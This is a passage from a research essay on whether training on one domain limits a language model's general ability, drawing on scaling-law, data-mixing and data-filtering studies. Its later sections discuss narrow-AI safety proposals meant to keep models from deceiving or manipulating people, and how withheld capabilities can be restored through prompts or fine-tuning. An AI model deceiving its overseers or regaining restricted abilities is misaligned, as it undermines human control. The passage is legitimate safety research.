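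Each step used the same total number of examples, divided equally among the tasks. A model trained on all six tasks for 2,300 steps had therefore seen as much two-bit parity as a parity-only model sees in about 380 steps. The six-task model left the plateau, while the parity-only model was still on it after a million steps.

The two-stage account doesn't apply here, because knowing linear regression doesn't give a model part of the answer to a parity problem. Kim and colleagues found that models on the plateau ignore the examples in the prompt. They recognise the type of task and give the best answer they can from the current question alone. To improve on any of these tasks, they have to start using the examples, and they seem to learn this sooner when they train on several tasks.

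The exception was Regbench, a task in which a model has to learn the rules of an artificial language generated by a random machine. Adding the other tasks didn't shorten the plateau for Regbench, although adding Regbench shortened theirs. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of variety as a general tendency.

### Cutting down a broad network

If breadth helps a model learn a narrow skill, a developer could train a broad network first and then remove whatever that skill doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this with networks that had learned two unrelated composite parity problems. They removed the neurons that mattered least for one problem and briefly retrained the network on that problem. The network could often still partly solve the other problem, because the two skills shared neurons. Further training with a penalty that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards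 zero separated the skills better and removed the unwanted one.

The researchers also compared ways of building a language model for Python. Cutting down Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and retraining it on Python took much less new data to reach a given loss than training a new network of the same size. But the comparison doesn't count the huge amount of text and code Llama had already trained on. The result shows that a broad model is a useful starting point for someone who already has one, but it doesn't show that learning Python requires broad data.

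Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Llama therefore doesn't appear to keep its knowledge of Python in a separate part of the network. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the reduced models could still do.

### Predicting loss from the mixture

Developers of general models usually ask which mixture of domains works best. Several groups have fitted data mixing laws, formulas that predict a model's loss on each domain from the proportions in its training data. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, propose

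$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,r_j\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on domain $i$ and $r_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the training data. The constant $c_i$ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and $k_i$ sets the size of the rest. The numbers $t_{ij}$ describe how the domains affect one another. If $t_{ij}$ is negative, training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$, and if it's positive, training on $j$ raises it.

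Ye and colleagues trained small models on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages, each on 30 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to 24 of the mixtures and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was about 0.04 on code and less than 0.01 on books and web pages. They also used their method to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. That model did about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the standard mixture.

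When the formula was fitted to five broader domains, most of the effects between domains were close to zero. The loss on a domain depended mainly on its own share of the data. Dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, while code and mathematics slightly raised the loss on prose. For several reasons, these fits are a poor guide to training on one domain, so they are only weak evidence that a model trained only on code would learn little of use elsewhere.

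One limitation of the data mixing laws is that they work by interpolation, as Ye and colleagues say. When they mixed only code and web pages, the share of code was between 25% and 75%. The three-domain experiment allowed shares from zero to 100%, but excluded mixtures that would have used up all the data in a domain.

The predicted loss without any English also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Ye and colleagues rejected a simple power law partly because its predictions become infinite as a domain's share approaches zero. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) uses a different formula, which Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, give as

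$$L_i = E_i + \frac{1}{\sum_j C_{ij}\,r_j^{\gamma_{ij}}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose that $i$ is English and that the English data contributes 2 to the sum in a mixture with 25% English. If code contributes 0.1, the removable part of the loss is $1/2.1$, or 0.476. If code contributes 0.2, it is $1/2.2$, or 0.455. Experimenters could easily miss a difference that small. Without any English, only code contributes, and the removable loss is about 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. Two fits that give nearly the same loss on mixtures can therefore differ by about a factor of two in the removable loss they predict for a code-only model.

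The difference between a small share of the training data and none matters even more at large scale. In a run of 18 trillion tokens, 1% English is 180 billion tokens, almost as much data as Aryabumi and colleagues used to train each of their smaller models. A model trained on that much English and 99% code could become fluent in English, while a model trained only on code couldn't read it at all.

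The laws may also fail to capture the skills that matter most for general reasoning. Dai and Zheng assume that domains share common basic skills, such as logic and arithmetic, and differ in rarer, specialised ones. If so, changing the mixture barely affects how well a model learns the shared skills, because every domain provides training in them. The shared skills then contribute a nearly constant amount to the loss, and the fit mostly measures competition between specialised skills. Small effects between domains are therefore compatible with a lot of shared learning.

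*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes methods that use single-domain models to predict the effect of a mixture. They approximate a model trained on mixed data by taking a weighted average of the single-domain models' predictions. If this approximation were exact, training on several domains together would add nothing to what the separate models had already learned. But it can fail, as in the parity experiment, where a single network trained on all the problems can solve the composite problem but an average of four networks that have each learned one group of bits can't.

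### Many subjects or many tasks

A dataset that covers one subject can contain far more tasks than one that covers many. The table gives examples.

| | Few distinct tasks | Many distinct tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | Millions of sums with 20-digit numbers | A large code corpus, or cellular automata with a new rule for every sequence |
| Many subjects | Weather reports, sports results and share prices written from fixed templates | General web text |

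Most of the evidence for breadth concerns the number of tasks. Every rule in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues was a linear regression problem, and every string task in *Only-IF* involved replacing letters. A frontier-scale run on code would have far more variety than either experiment. Even if most projects in The Stack v3 duplicate one another, the rest could contain millions of different problems.

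Tasks also have to differ in the right ways. Models trained on thousands of string rules with the same strict pattern were poorly prepared for ordinary strings. Programs vary widely in what they calculate, but their instructions are nearly always exact. A model trained only on code would get little practice with vague requests, unreliable evidence or people who disagree about the facts, and adding another million programs might not change that.

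Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence that other subjects can help a specialised model. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a code model with 6.7 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples and tested it on programming problems. With only coding examples, it averaged 64.2%. Replacing 2,000 of them with general instructions raised the score to 67.1%, slightly more than the 66.4% from 75,000 coding examples, but replacing 5,000 gave only 64.5%. The problems were in English, so the general instructions may have helped the model understand the questions rather than reason better. The experiment also added these instructions after pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a code model needs other subjects from the start.

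The importance of training on varied subjects may depend on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues contrast two possibilities. A general model might be a large collection of mechanisms for particular tasks. In that case, a code-only model would have the mechanisms used in programming but lack many of the others. Or its intelligence might come mainly from a single general algorithm. A sufficiently varied collection of programs might then be enough to teach that algorithm, and the model would mostly need to learn the language and facts of each new subject.

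## Whether error outside the domain reaches a floor as scale grows

If training on code teaches a model a general algorithm, its predictions in other domains should keep improving as the training run grows, but if it teaches mostly the mechanisms used in programming, they should improve for a while and then level off. Researchers can look for this leveling off by testing models of many sizes on a domain that none of them trained on.

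### A formula for loss on another domain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 small models, 88 on each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, to StarCoder, which they describe as entirely code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the smallest runs took $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The researchers measured each model's loss on the other datasets and on multiple-choice questions.

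For a model trained on domain A and tested on domain B, they propose

$$L_B = K\,(L_A - E_A)^{\kappa} + E_{B\mid A}$$

$L_A$ and $L_B$ are the model's losses on the two domains. $E_A$ is the constant term in the scaling law for A, so $L_A - E_A$ is the excess loss that more training can still remove. $K$ and $\kappa$ relate excess loss on A to excess loss on B. $E_{B\mid A}$ is the transfer floor, the loss on B that would remain even if the model predicted A as well as possible.

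To estimate the floor, they fitted an ordinary scaling law to the losses on B of the 88 models trained on A, and used its constant term. They also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each of the six datasets and left these models out of the fits to test the curves' predictions. The predictions were usually good, but less reliable for some of the multiple-choice tests.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that $E_A$ is 1.0 and the transfer floor is 3.0, and that a small model has a loss of 1.4 on A and 4.0 on B. Each row of the table uses about 20 times as much compute as the one above it, which halves the excess loss on A. (A factor of 20 is roughly what the fit for StarCoder implies.)

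| Loss on A | Loss on B if $\kappa = 2$ | Loss on B if $\kappa = 1$ | Loss on B if $\kappa = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.400 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.200 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| 1.100 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| 1.050 | 3.02 | 3.13 | 3.35 |
| 1.025 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.25 |

With $\kappa = 2$, the loss on B has almost stopped falling by the third row. Over the last two rows, compute increases 400-fold and the remaining excess loss on A falls by three-quarters, but the loss on B falls only from 3.06 to 3.00. If a model trained directly on B could reach 2.0, no amount of training on A would close the gap.

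When $\kappa$ is below 1, each further improvement on A brings a larger improvement on B than the last. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this increasing returns and found it on most of the multiple-choice tests. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, $\kappa$ was 0.36 on the easy science questions in ARC-Easy (a different test from the ARC grid puzzles) and 0.53 on a set of academic questions about science and mathematics. The researchers suggest that material like these questions is rare in the training data, so models learn it late.

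Increasing returns may sound like a reason to doubt that there is a ceiling, but the floor in the formula is the same whatever $\kappa$ is. A low $\kappa$ also means that the model approaches the floor more slowly as compute grows. If the excess loss on A shrinks in proportion to $C^{-a}$, where $C$ is the compute, then

$$L_B - E_{B\mid A} \;\propto\; C^{-a\kappa}$$

In the last row of the table, the model with $\kappa = 0.5$ is still the furthest from the floor. This is why *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite labels for the same formula. It calls a $\kappa$ above 1 "accelerating" because the excess loss on B then shrinks by a larger proportion than the excess loss on A.

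### The floors for models trained on code

Luo and colleagues saw no sign that loss on code was levelling off in the range they tested, so a larger code-only run should keep improving on code, but its loss on English could still stop falling. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found diminishing returns in the other direction. Models trained on datasets with little or no code improved little at predicting the code in StarCoder as they became very good at English.

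They also extended each curve to its estimated floor, which was often well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on the second dataset. This was true even of SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, two general mixtures that seem quite similar.

They published only one figure for a code-only model's transfer floor. It is for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a description of an everyday situation. The loss here is on the words of the correct ending.

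| Training data | Estimated floor on HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2.08 |
| SlimPajama | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 2.10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.12 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 2.39 |
| StarCoder (code) | 2.48 |

The gap between the code and FineWeb-Edu floors is 0.36, so at those floors the FineWeb-Edu model would give each token of the correct ending about 1.4 times as much probability as the code model would, on average.

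The gap looks much larger in terms of compute. According to the published fits, a FineWeb-Edu model would reach a HellaSwag loss of 2.48 with about 1.2 billion parameters and 13 billion tokens. That takes $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than a millionth of $10^{26}$. If the fits hold, a code-only model of any size would do no better on HellaSwag than this small model. Combining the fitted formulas gives a rough prediction of about 2.56 for the loss of a code-only run of $10^{26}$ operations, which is already close to its floor.

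Models trained on pure code might have a higher floor. If Brandfonbrener and colleagues used StarCoderBase's training data in full, their "code" models were also trained on a good deal of English. The researchers mention English inside code as one possible reason why losses on such different datasets are so closely related. Another is that models trained on different data learn some of the same structures, perhaps including in-context learning.

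### What determines the floor

Scaling up would not help much if the training data fixes the curve relating one loss to another and a larger model only moves further along it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They changed one feature of the training at a time and checked whether the curve changed.

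The choice of training data had by far the largest effect on loss. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once, and the optimisation settings had almost no effect. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, hardly changed the loss. For example, a 417-million-parameter transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 2.24 on academic questions. The same network trained on a similar amount of C4, another collection of web pages, had a loss of 5.33. A Mamba model trained on C4 had a loss of 5.04, close to that of the C4 transformer.

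These results count against the idea that a code-only model would generalise in a new way simply because it was large. But the models were small, and none was trained only on code or mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also studied only standard training methods. They cite earlier research in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translated into accuracy, so a better method might shift the curve.

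Training methods made a large difference to the electrocardiogram models, and the type of network mattered too. Li, Bonassi and colleagues trained over 120 models of up to 200 million parameters on 2.3 million heart recordings. They then tested the models on recordings from other datasets by training a simple classifier on each model's internal representations. On unfamiliar clinical tasks, models that had learned from unlabelled recordings transferred up to 7.6 times as efficiently as models trained to predict diagnoses.

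This suggests that the data alone doesn't determine how well a model transfers, even when all the data comes from one domain. It doesn't necessarily contradict *LLMs on the Line*, where every model learned to predict the next token.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues define the floor as the loss on B of the best possible predictor of A. But two models could predict code equally well and make completely different predictions about a poem. A model's predictions about the poem depend on how its network and training method extend what it learned from code.

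If two domains share no symbols, error outside the training domain may never reach a floor. A model trained only on DNA learns that the letter E never appears. With more training, it gives E a probability closer to zero, so its loss on English could rise without limit.

### How much a little new data helps

The transfer floor applies to a model that gets no training on the second domain. Hernandez and colleagues began the study of scaling laws for transfer in 2021 by measuring what happens when a model does get some. When Python data was scarce, they found that the effective data transferred followed

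$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\,\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore got 2.4 times as much benefit from its pretraining. With a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models continued to improve.

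This formula has no floor, but the benefit of pretraining grows slowly with model size. Hernandez and colleagues extended the formula to a single character of Python, as a rough stand-in for no fine-tuning. At the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), pretraining on text was equivalent to about 370 million characters of Python. The same formula gives about 670 million characters for a model with 910 billion parameters, the upper end of the sizes estimated earlier for frontier scale. That is a tiny fraction of the code in The Stack v3. Hernandez and colleagues call their extrapolation speculative, and mine extends it to a larger model.

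Some of that benefit may also have come from Python in the text corpus. To check, the researchers added a known amount of Python, equal to 0.3% of the text. The text-only models already seemed to perform as if they had trained on about that much Python, so if stray Python explained their ability, the researchers expected the effective amount to double. It rose 4.5 times, and they concluded that most of the original benefit was real transfer.

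I find this unconvincing. The result shows that each character of Python mixed into text helped as much as about 3.5 characters of Python in training from scratch. If the benefit is proportional to the amount added, stray Python could explain the original result even if it made up only 0.09% of the corpus.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, used more varied data. Barnett took 15 checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved after between 0.5 billion and 299 billion tokens of pretraining on a broad text corpus, and fine-tuned each on samples of 10 to 1,100 tokens from five datasets. Barnett then fitted the earlier formula to the results, where $G$ is the transfer gap and $E$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited fine-tuning.

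With unlimited pretraining and no fine-tuning, the predicted loss is $G + E$, which corresponds to the transfer floor. Fine-tuning on $f$ tokens shrinks $G$ to $G f^{-\beta}$. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Barnett's fitted values.

| Second dataset | $G$ | $E$ | Floor with no fine-tuning | Floor after 1,100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.54 | 3.11 | 1.62 |
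| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 2.67 | 1.91 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 | 3.23 | 2.79 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 1.92 | 1.87 |

On the four text datasets, loss fell smoothly as pretraining increased. On the cat genome it was erratic, and more pretraining on text had no clear benefit. Yet the fitted transfer gap for the genome was one of the smallest. Barnett explains this by the high value of $E$, which implies that the genome contains little the model could learn. If there is little to learn, a pretrained model can't do much worse than one that has learned it all. Random digits would have a small transfer gap for the same reason.

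A value of $E$ estimated from at most 1,100 letters or groups of letters isn't a property of the genome itself. Evo 2 trained on trillions of letters and could identify some biological patterns that a sample this small couldn't reveal.

The largest gap was for the fictional encyclopedia, a set of biographies written by GPT-3.5 in ordinary English. They describe invented people, cultures and wars, so a new reader can't know the names or the history. According to the fit, about 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data would remove more than half of the gap. A high floor can therefore be easy to lower, so a developer who wants a model to stay narrow can't rely on a floor measured before fine-tuning.

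Barnett didn't test whether the gap shrinks as models get larger, though earlier results made this seem plausible. If the gap does shrink, a floor estimated from small models would be too high for a frontier-scale model.

### Estimating a floor from small runs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' largest runs, at $10^{21}$ operations, were far below frontier scale. They say floors are hard to estimate and suspect that bad estimates cause many of their failed predictions. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors in estimating the floor are tied to errors in estimating the slope. A curve that falls quickly towards a high floor can look much like one that falls slowly towards a low floor.

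The code-only models show how much this matters. Their combined fits give a HellaSwag loss of about 4.7 at the smallest compute budget and 3.4 at the largest one used in fitting, with a floor of 2.48. If the real floor were 2.12, the same as for FineWeb-Edu, a curve that falls more slowly could still match those two losses. The table compares the two curves.

| Compute | Floor of 2.48 | Floor of 2.12 |
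|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{17}$ | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| $4.84 \times 10^{19}$ | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| $10^{21}$ | 3.01 | 2.95 |
| $10^{26}$ | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Between the first two rows, the curves are never more than about 0.03 apart. At $10^{21}$ operations they differ by 2%, and the best methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried had average errors of 1.2% to 1.6% for HellaSwag at that size. Their fit used 88 models of different shapes, so it draws on more information than a single curve. Even so, the experiments aren't enough to confidently rule out that a code-only model would eventually catch up on this test.

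Some of the fitted floors are hard to believe. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the floor on ARC-Easy is 0.07, which would require a model to give each token of the correct answers a probability of about 93%. That is very high for questions whose answers could be worded in several ways. The estimated floor is also far below the fitted losses, which are about 2.9 for a run of $10^{21}$ operations and 1.2 for one of $10^{26}$.

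A different formula can remove the separate floors. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, analysed 52 publicly available models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They assume that each test has a single floor for all models, and that the mixture of training data changes only how fast the loss approaches that floor.

Removing code from one training mixture lowered the exponent on the amount of data from 0.45 to 0.18 on the programming test HumanEval. Halving the removable loss then takes about 47 times as much data, instead of about 5 times. Halving it five times would take roughly 200 million times as much, instead of 2,000 times. So even a model with no transfer floor might never make that much progress in practice.

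These estimates come mostly from comparing existing models, and Hamidieh and colleagues describe them as associations. The public models cover only a limited range of data mixtures, so it is hard to separate one domain's effect from another's. The fitted benefit of mathematics data on HumanEval is nearly three times that of code, which is difficult to take literally. None of the models was trained on anything close to a single domain.

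Loss may not follow one curve at every scale. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) cites research on "broken" scaling laws, which switch from one power law to another. If a general method became useful to a code model only after the model had learned the common patterns, loss might appear to reach a floor in small runs but fall below it in a larger one. This is speculative, but curves fitted to small runs couldn't rule it out.

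### From a floor in loss to a ceiling on reasoning

A code-trained model's loss on English depends on vocabulary, idioms, names and facts, which affect far more tokens than difficult inferences do. So even an accurately measured floor in that loss wouldn't measure the model's reasoning.

Suppose one token in 500 depends on a multi-step inference, and a model that can't make the inference guesses evenly among four possibilities. Making every such inference correctly would lower the model's average loss by only $\ln 4 / 500$, or about 0.003. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.36 gap between the HellaSwag floors for code and FineWeb-Edu. With these invented numbers, a model could go from making none of these inferences to making all of them without visibly changing its loss. The gap could also come entirely from missing vocabulary and everyday knowledge.

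Loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions is closer to what matters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models with the same loss on a test generally had similar error rates, whatever data they had trained on, so a floor on HellaSwag loss probably limits HellaSwag accuracy. But HellaSwag depends heavily on knowing how people behave in ordinary situations, which code rarely describes.

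Accuracy on harder tests can stay at chance until the loss falls below some threshold, so the position of the floor could decide whether a model shows any ability on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had a Mamba model whose loss on difficult science questions followed the formula closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance. If a code-only model's floor were above the threshold, its accuracy would stay at chance at any scale. A slightly lower floor could let it answer many of the questions, so a small error in estimating the floor could reverse the prediction.

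Tests that use a model's own symbols avoid most of these problems. The largest Evo 2 model was no better than the middle one at inferring bit-string rules, and missing vocabulary can't explain that. The result is weak evidence of a ceiling, but it is more relevant to reasoning than any error floor on English text.

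## Whether narrow data would keep an AI system narrow

If training on one domain limited a model's reasoning outside it, anyone hoping to get a general model from code or DNA would be disappointed. Some safety researchers would welcome the limit, because they want AI that is very good at useful work and poor at most other things, including deceiving people. To rely on narrow training for this, developers would need good reason to think that general ability is absent and will stay absent, not just that nobody has found it.

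### Proposals for narrow AI

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building advanced AI safely. One of them, STEM AI, is close to single-domain training. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes, to check that the model's computation was confined to these subjects. The hope is that a model with no detailed understanding of people would be much worse at deceiving them. It could still bring large economic benefits through progress on problems such as protein folding.

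Hubinger didn't think narrow data would be enough, because a model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models that consider more. Code would therefore be an awkward choice of domain, since people build AI systems by programming. Hubinger also pointed out that STEM AI couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, but the technology it produced might help others build dangerous AI.

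In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) had already made a detailed case for AI systems that don't model people. Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. Engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows little about human judgment, but an AI with a detailed model of what people approve of may have found a bad design that people will like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows. They also expect bugs to be more dangerous in a system that understands people, because such a system needs fewer changes to become one that manipulates them.

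Training data is only one of the means they consider. They think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. But they doubt that any task is free of information about people, since even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. They also admit it's hard to give such a system useful work, because describing what people want is difficult without a model of people.

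The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argue for "tool AI" but rely much less on training data to limit what it can do. Aguirre worries about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks any one of the three is easier to control, so making it narrow is only one option. He would enforce the limits by law, with a cap on computation that starts at $10^{27}$ operations and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three. Developers who show that a system is narrow, weak or passive could get lighter treatment.

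The frontier-scale run considered here would fall below Aguirre's cap. Aguirre also expects some specialised systems to start out broad, for example with half the compute going to general pretraining and half to the specialty. Such a system would be an expert in one field but would also know a good deal about others.

*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. By this definition, even a very broadly trained model would qualify if its developers could show that they controlled it. Tegmark wants them to show this with numbers, as jet engine makers do with failure rates.

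Tegmark has also considered making systems narrow through training, in the paper on parity experiments he co-authored with Michaud and others. They suggest that narrow systems could have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand and verify. They add that operating independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so people might find it easier to stay in control of a collection of narrow tools. But they also found that some narrow skills need broader data, which makes such tools harder to build from scratch.

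### How European regulators treat large narrow models

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that sell or release "general-purpose" models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. They count code as text. A frontier-scale code model would use at least 100 times the threshold amount of compute, so it would be presumed general-purpose.

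The developer could argue otherwise. The Commission gives several examples of models trained with $10^{24}$ operations that wouldn't count as general-purpose. A model for transcribing speech generates text and is over the threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. Chess and weather models normally don't meet the rule because they don't generate language, images or video. Evo 2 was trained with more than 20 times the threshold, but it generates DNA sequences, so officials would probably treat it like a weather model.

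The exception depends on what a model can do, whatever its training data. The Commission treats training on broad text as a sign of generality, but a company couldn't escape the rules just by showing that its training data was all code. It would need evidence that the model could perform only a narrow set of tasks.

A second threshold applies at $10^{25}$ operations, the low end of frontier scale. General-purpose models above it are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines.

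### Three claims about narrow models

The idea that narrow data would keep a model narrow combines three claims:

- A model trained on one domain lacks ability outside it.
- A larger training run on the same domain wouldn't supply that ability.
- Nobody could supply it cheaply afterwards, through more training, documents in the prompt or connections to other software.

The evidence is mixed on whether single-domain models lack ability elsewhere. The mathematics models that Hassid and colleagues trained scored zero at programming, though the format of their answers may explain much of that. Small code-only models scored above chance on reasoning tests in English, but their training data included English. Evo 2 inferred some rules about strings of bits that have nothing to do with biology. A model can therefore have some abstract ability outside its domain without any knowledge of other subjects.

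An understanding of people would be especially hard to keep out of a code model. Comments and bug reports show how programmers explain things and argue with one another. Even if these were removed, a payroll program would still contain information about salaries and holidays, and a spam filter might list phrases that fraudsters use to fool people. A model could learn something about human behaviour from either. DNA data would contain less of this information, but a model trained only on DNA couldn't read instructions, so it would be useful for far fewer jobs.

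### Withholding one subject from a general model

The claims about scale and later training are harder to test because nobody has a frontier-scale single-domain model. In related work, researchers have trained models on nearly everything except one subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone plan a biological attack. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training corpus. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from random weights on 550 billion tokens. Training each model takes about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 0.2% of the low end of frontier scale.

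The researchers measured the missing knowledge with a public test whose questions stand in for dangerous information. The test has four options per question, yet always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which a model scores each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, filtering also reduced scores, though slightly less than the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

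The filtered models' ignorance was fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text about the withheld subject, and the models strongly resisted learning it over 10,000 training steps. Methods that suppress knowledge after training had failed with less than a tenth as much text. When the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text, the filtered models learned nothing about the withheld subject, while one of the leading suppression methods quickly stopped working. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to much more training.

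Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about football may contain a sentence about a knee operation, and a model can learn from such passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford tried to filter out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving the closely related subject of biology. They trained a small classifier to mark the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages. In one version, the model still read the marked tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced the marked tokens with a blank marker.

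The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with blanks in place of the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 as much compute. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 as much compute. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects.

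The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. If all the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would then be smaller than any in the experiment.

### What more scale does to a withheld subject

For both kinds of filtering, the slowdown increased with model size. This means that a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one as both get larger, but it can still be improving, so the result doesn't show that scale makes a filtered model narrower.

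Suppose the medical loss of unfiltered models falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$, where $C$ is compute, and that of filtered models in proportion to $C^{-b}$, with $b$ smaller than $a$. If an unfiltered model needs compute $C'$ to match a filtered model trained with compute $C$, then

$$C' \propto C^{\,b/a} \qquad\qquad \frac{C}{C'} \propto C^{\,1-b/a}$$

The ratio on the right is the slowdown. If $b$ were a quarter of $a$, training the filtered model with 10,000 times as much compute would improve it as much as ten times the compute improves an unfiltered one, so the slowdown would become 1,000 times larger. The quarter is an invented number, but Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve at medicine with a smaller exponent than unfiltered ones. It is unsettled whether filtered models eventually stop improving, which is the same question as whether a transfer floor exists.

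Filtering may also work less well on other subjects. Medical exams and the test of biological knowledge mostly measure recall of facts. Hacking ability would probably be harder to filter out, because it depends more on understanding how programs work, which a model can learn from ordinary code. A programmer who knows a system well can often see where it will fail without having read about attacks on it.

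### Missing knowledge and missing reasoning

A developer can be more confident that a model lacks some knowledge than that it lacks a way of reasoning. Suppose the training data contains nothing about a particular shop, and the shop's telephone number ends in seven random digits. A model of any size has a one in ten million chance of guessing them. More training on the same data won't help, because the digits aren't in the data and can't be inferred from it.

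The same reasoning methods appear in many subjects. A mechanic looking for a fault, a doctor making a diagnosis and a programmer fixing a bug all rule out possible causes one at a time. Removing medicine from a corpus removes the names of diseases but leaves plenty of practice at elimination. A corpus containing only code would also provide that practice, although a model might learn the method in a form that works only on code.

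The distinction isn't always clear, because a model can work out some facts from others. A chemist can predict many properties of a compound no one has made, and a stronger model might make longer chains of such predictions. Withholding facts is therefore most reliable when they are arbitrary or can be discovered only by experiment.

Missing facts are also easy to supply. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could read and reason about a subject they had never learned. A million facts of 30 bits each would fit in less than four megabytes, so missing knowledge reliably limits such a model only while the developer controls what it can read.

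O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs a model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted database for trusted users and give everyone else the model without the database. They also note that a model with a search tool may add little danger if a person could find the same information by searching.

A single-domain model might be harder to inform this way. Evo 2 couldn't use an English abstract because it lacks the language as well as the facts, though a model trained on code with its comments probably could.

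### Adding abilities after training

Even when a model can't use a document in the prompt, a developer can train it further. In most of the experiments by Hassid and colleagues, starting training with 10 billion tokens of general text brought specialised models noticeably closer to fully pretrained ones. For a model with 290 billion parameters, training on that much text would take about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than 0.2% of those used in a run at the low end of frontier scale. Nobody knows whether 10 billion tokens would make much difference to a model of that size, or whether general text would help as much at the end of training as at the start.

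Barnett's fits give even less reason to rely on narrowness, because a tiny amount of fine-tuning removed much of the transfer gap on a set of invented biographies. The filtered biology models stayed ignorant for longer, but the two experiments measured different things. Barnett measured loss, which can fall quickly as a model picks up the vocabulary and style of a new kind of text. The biology experiment used exam questions, which require particular facts.

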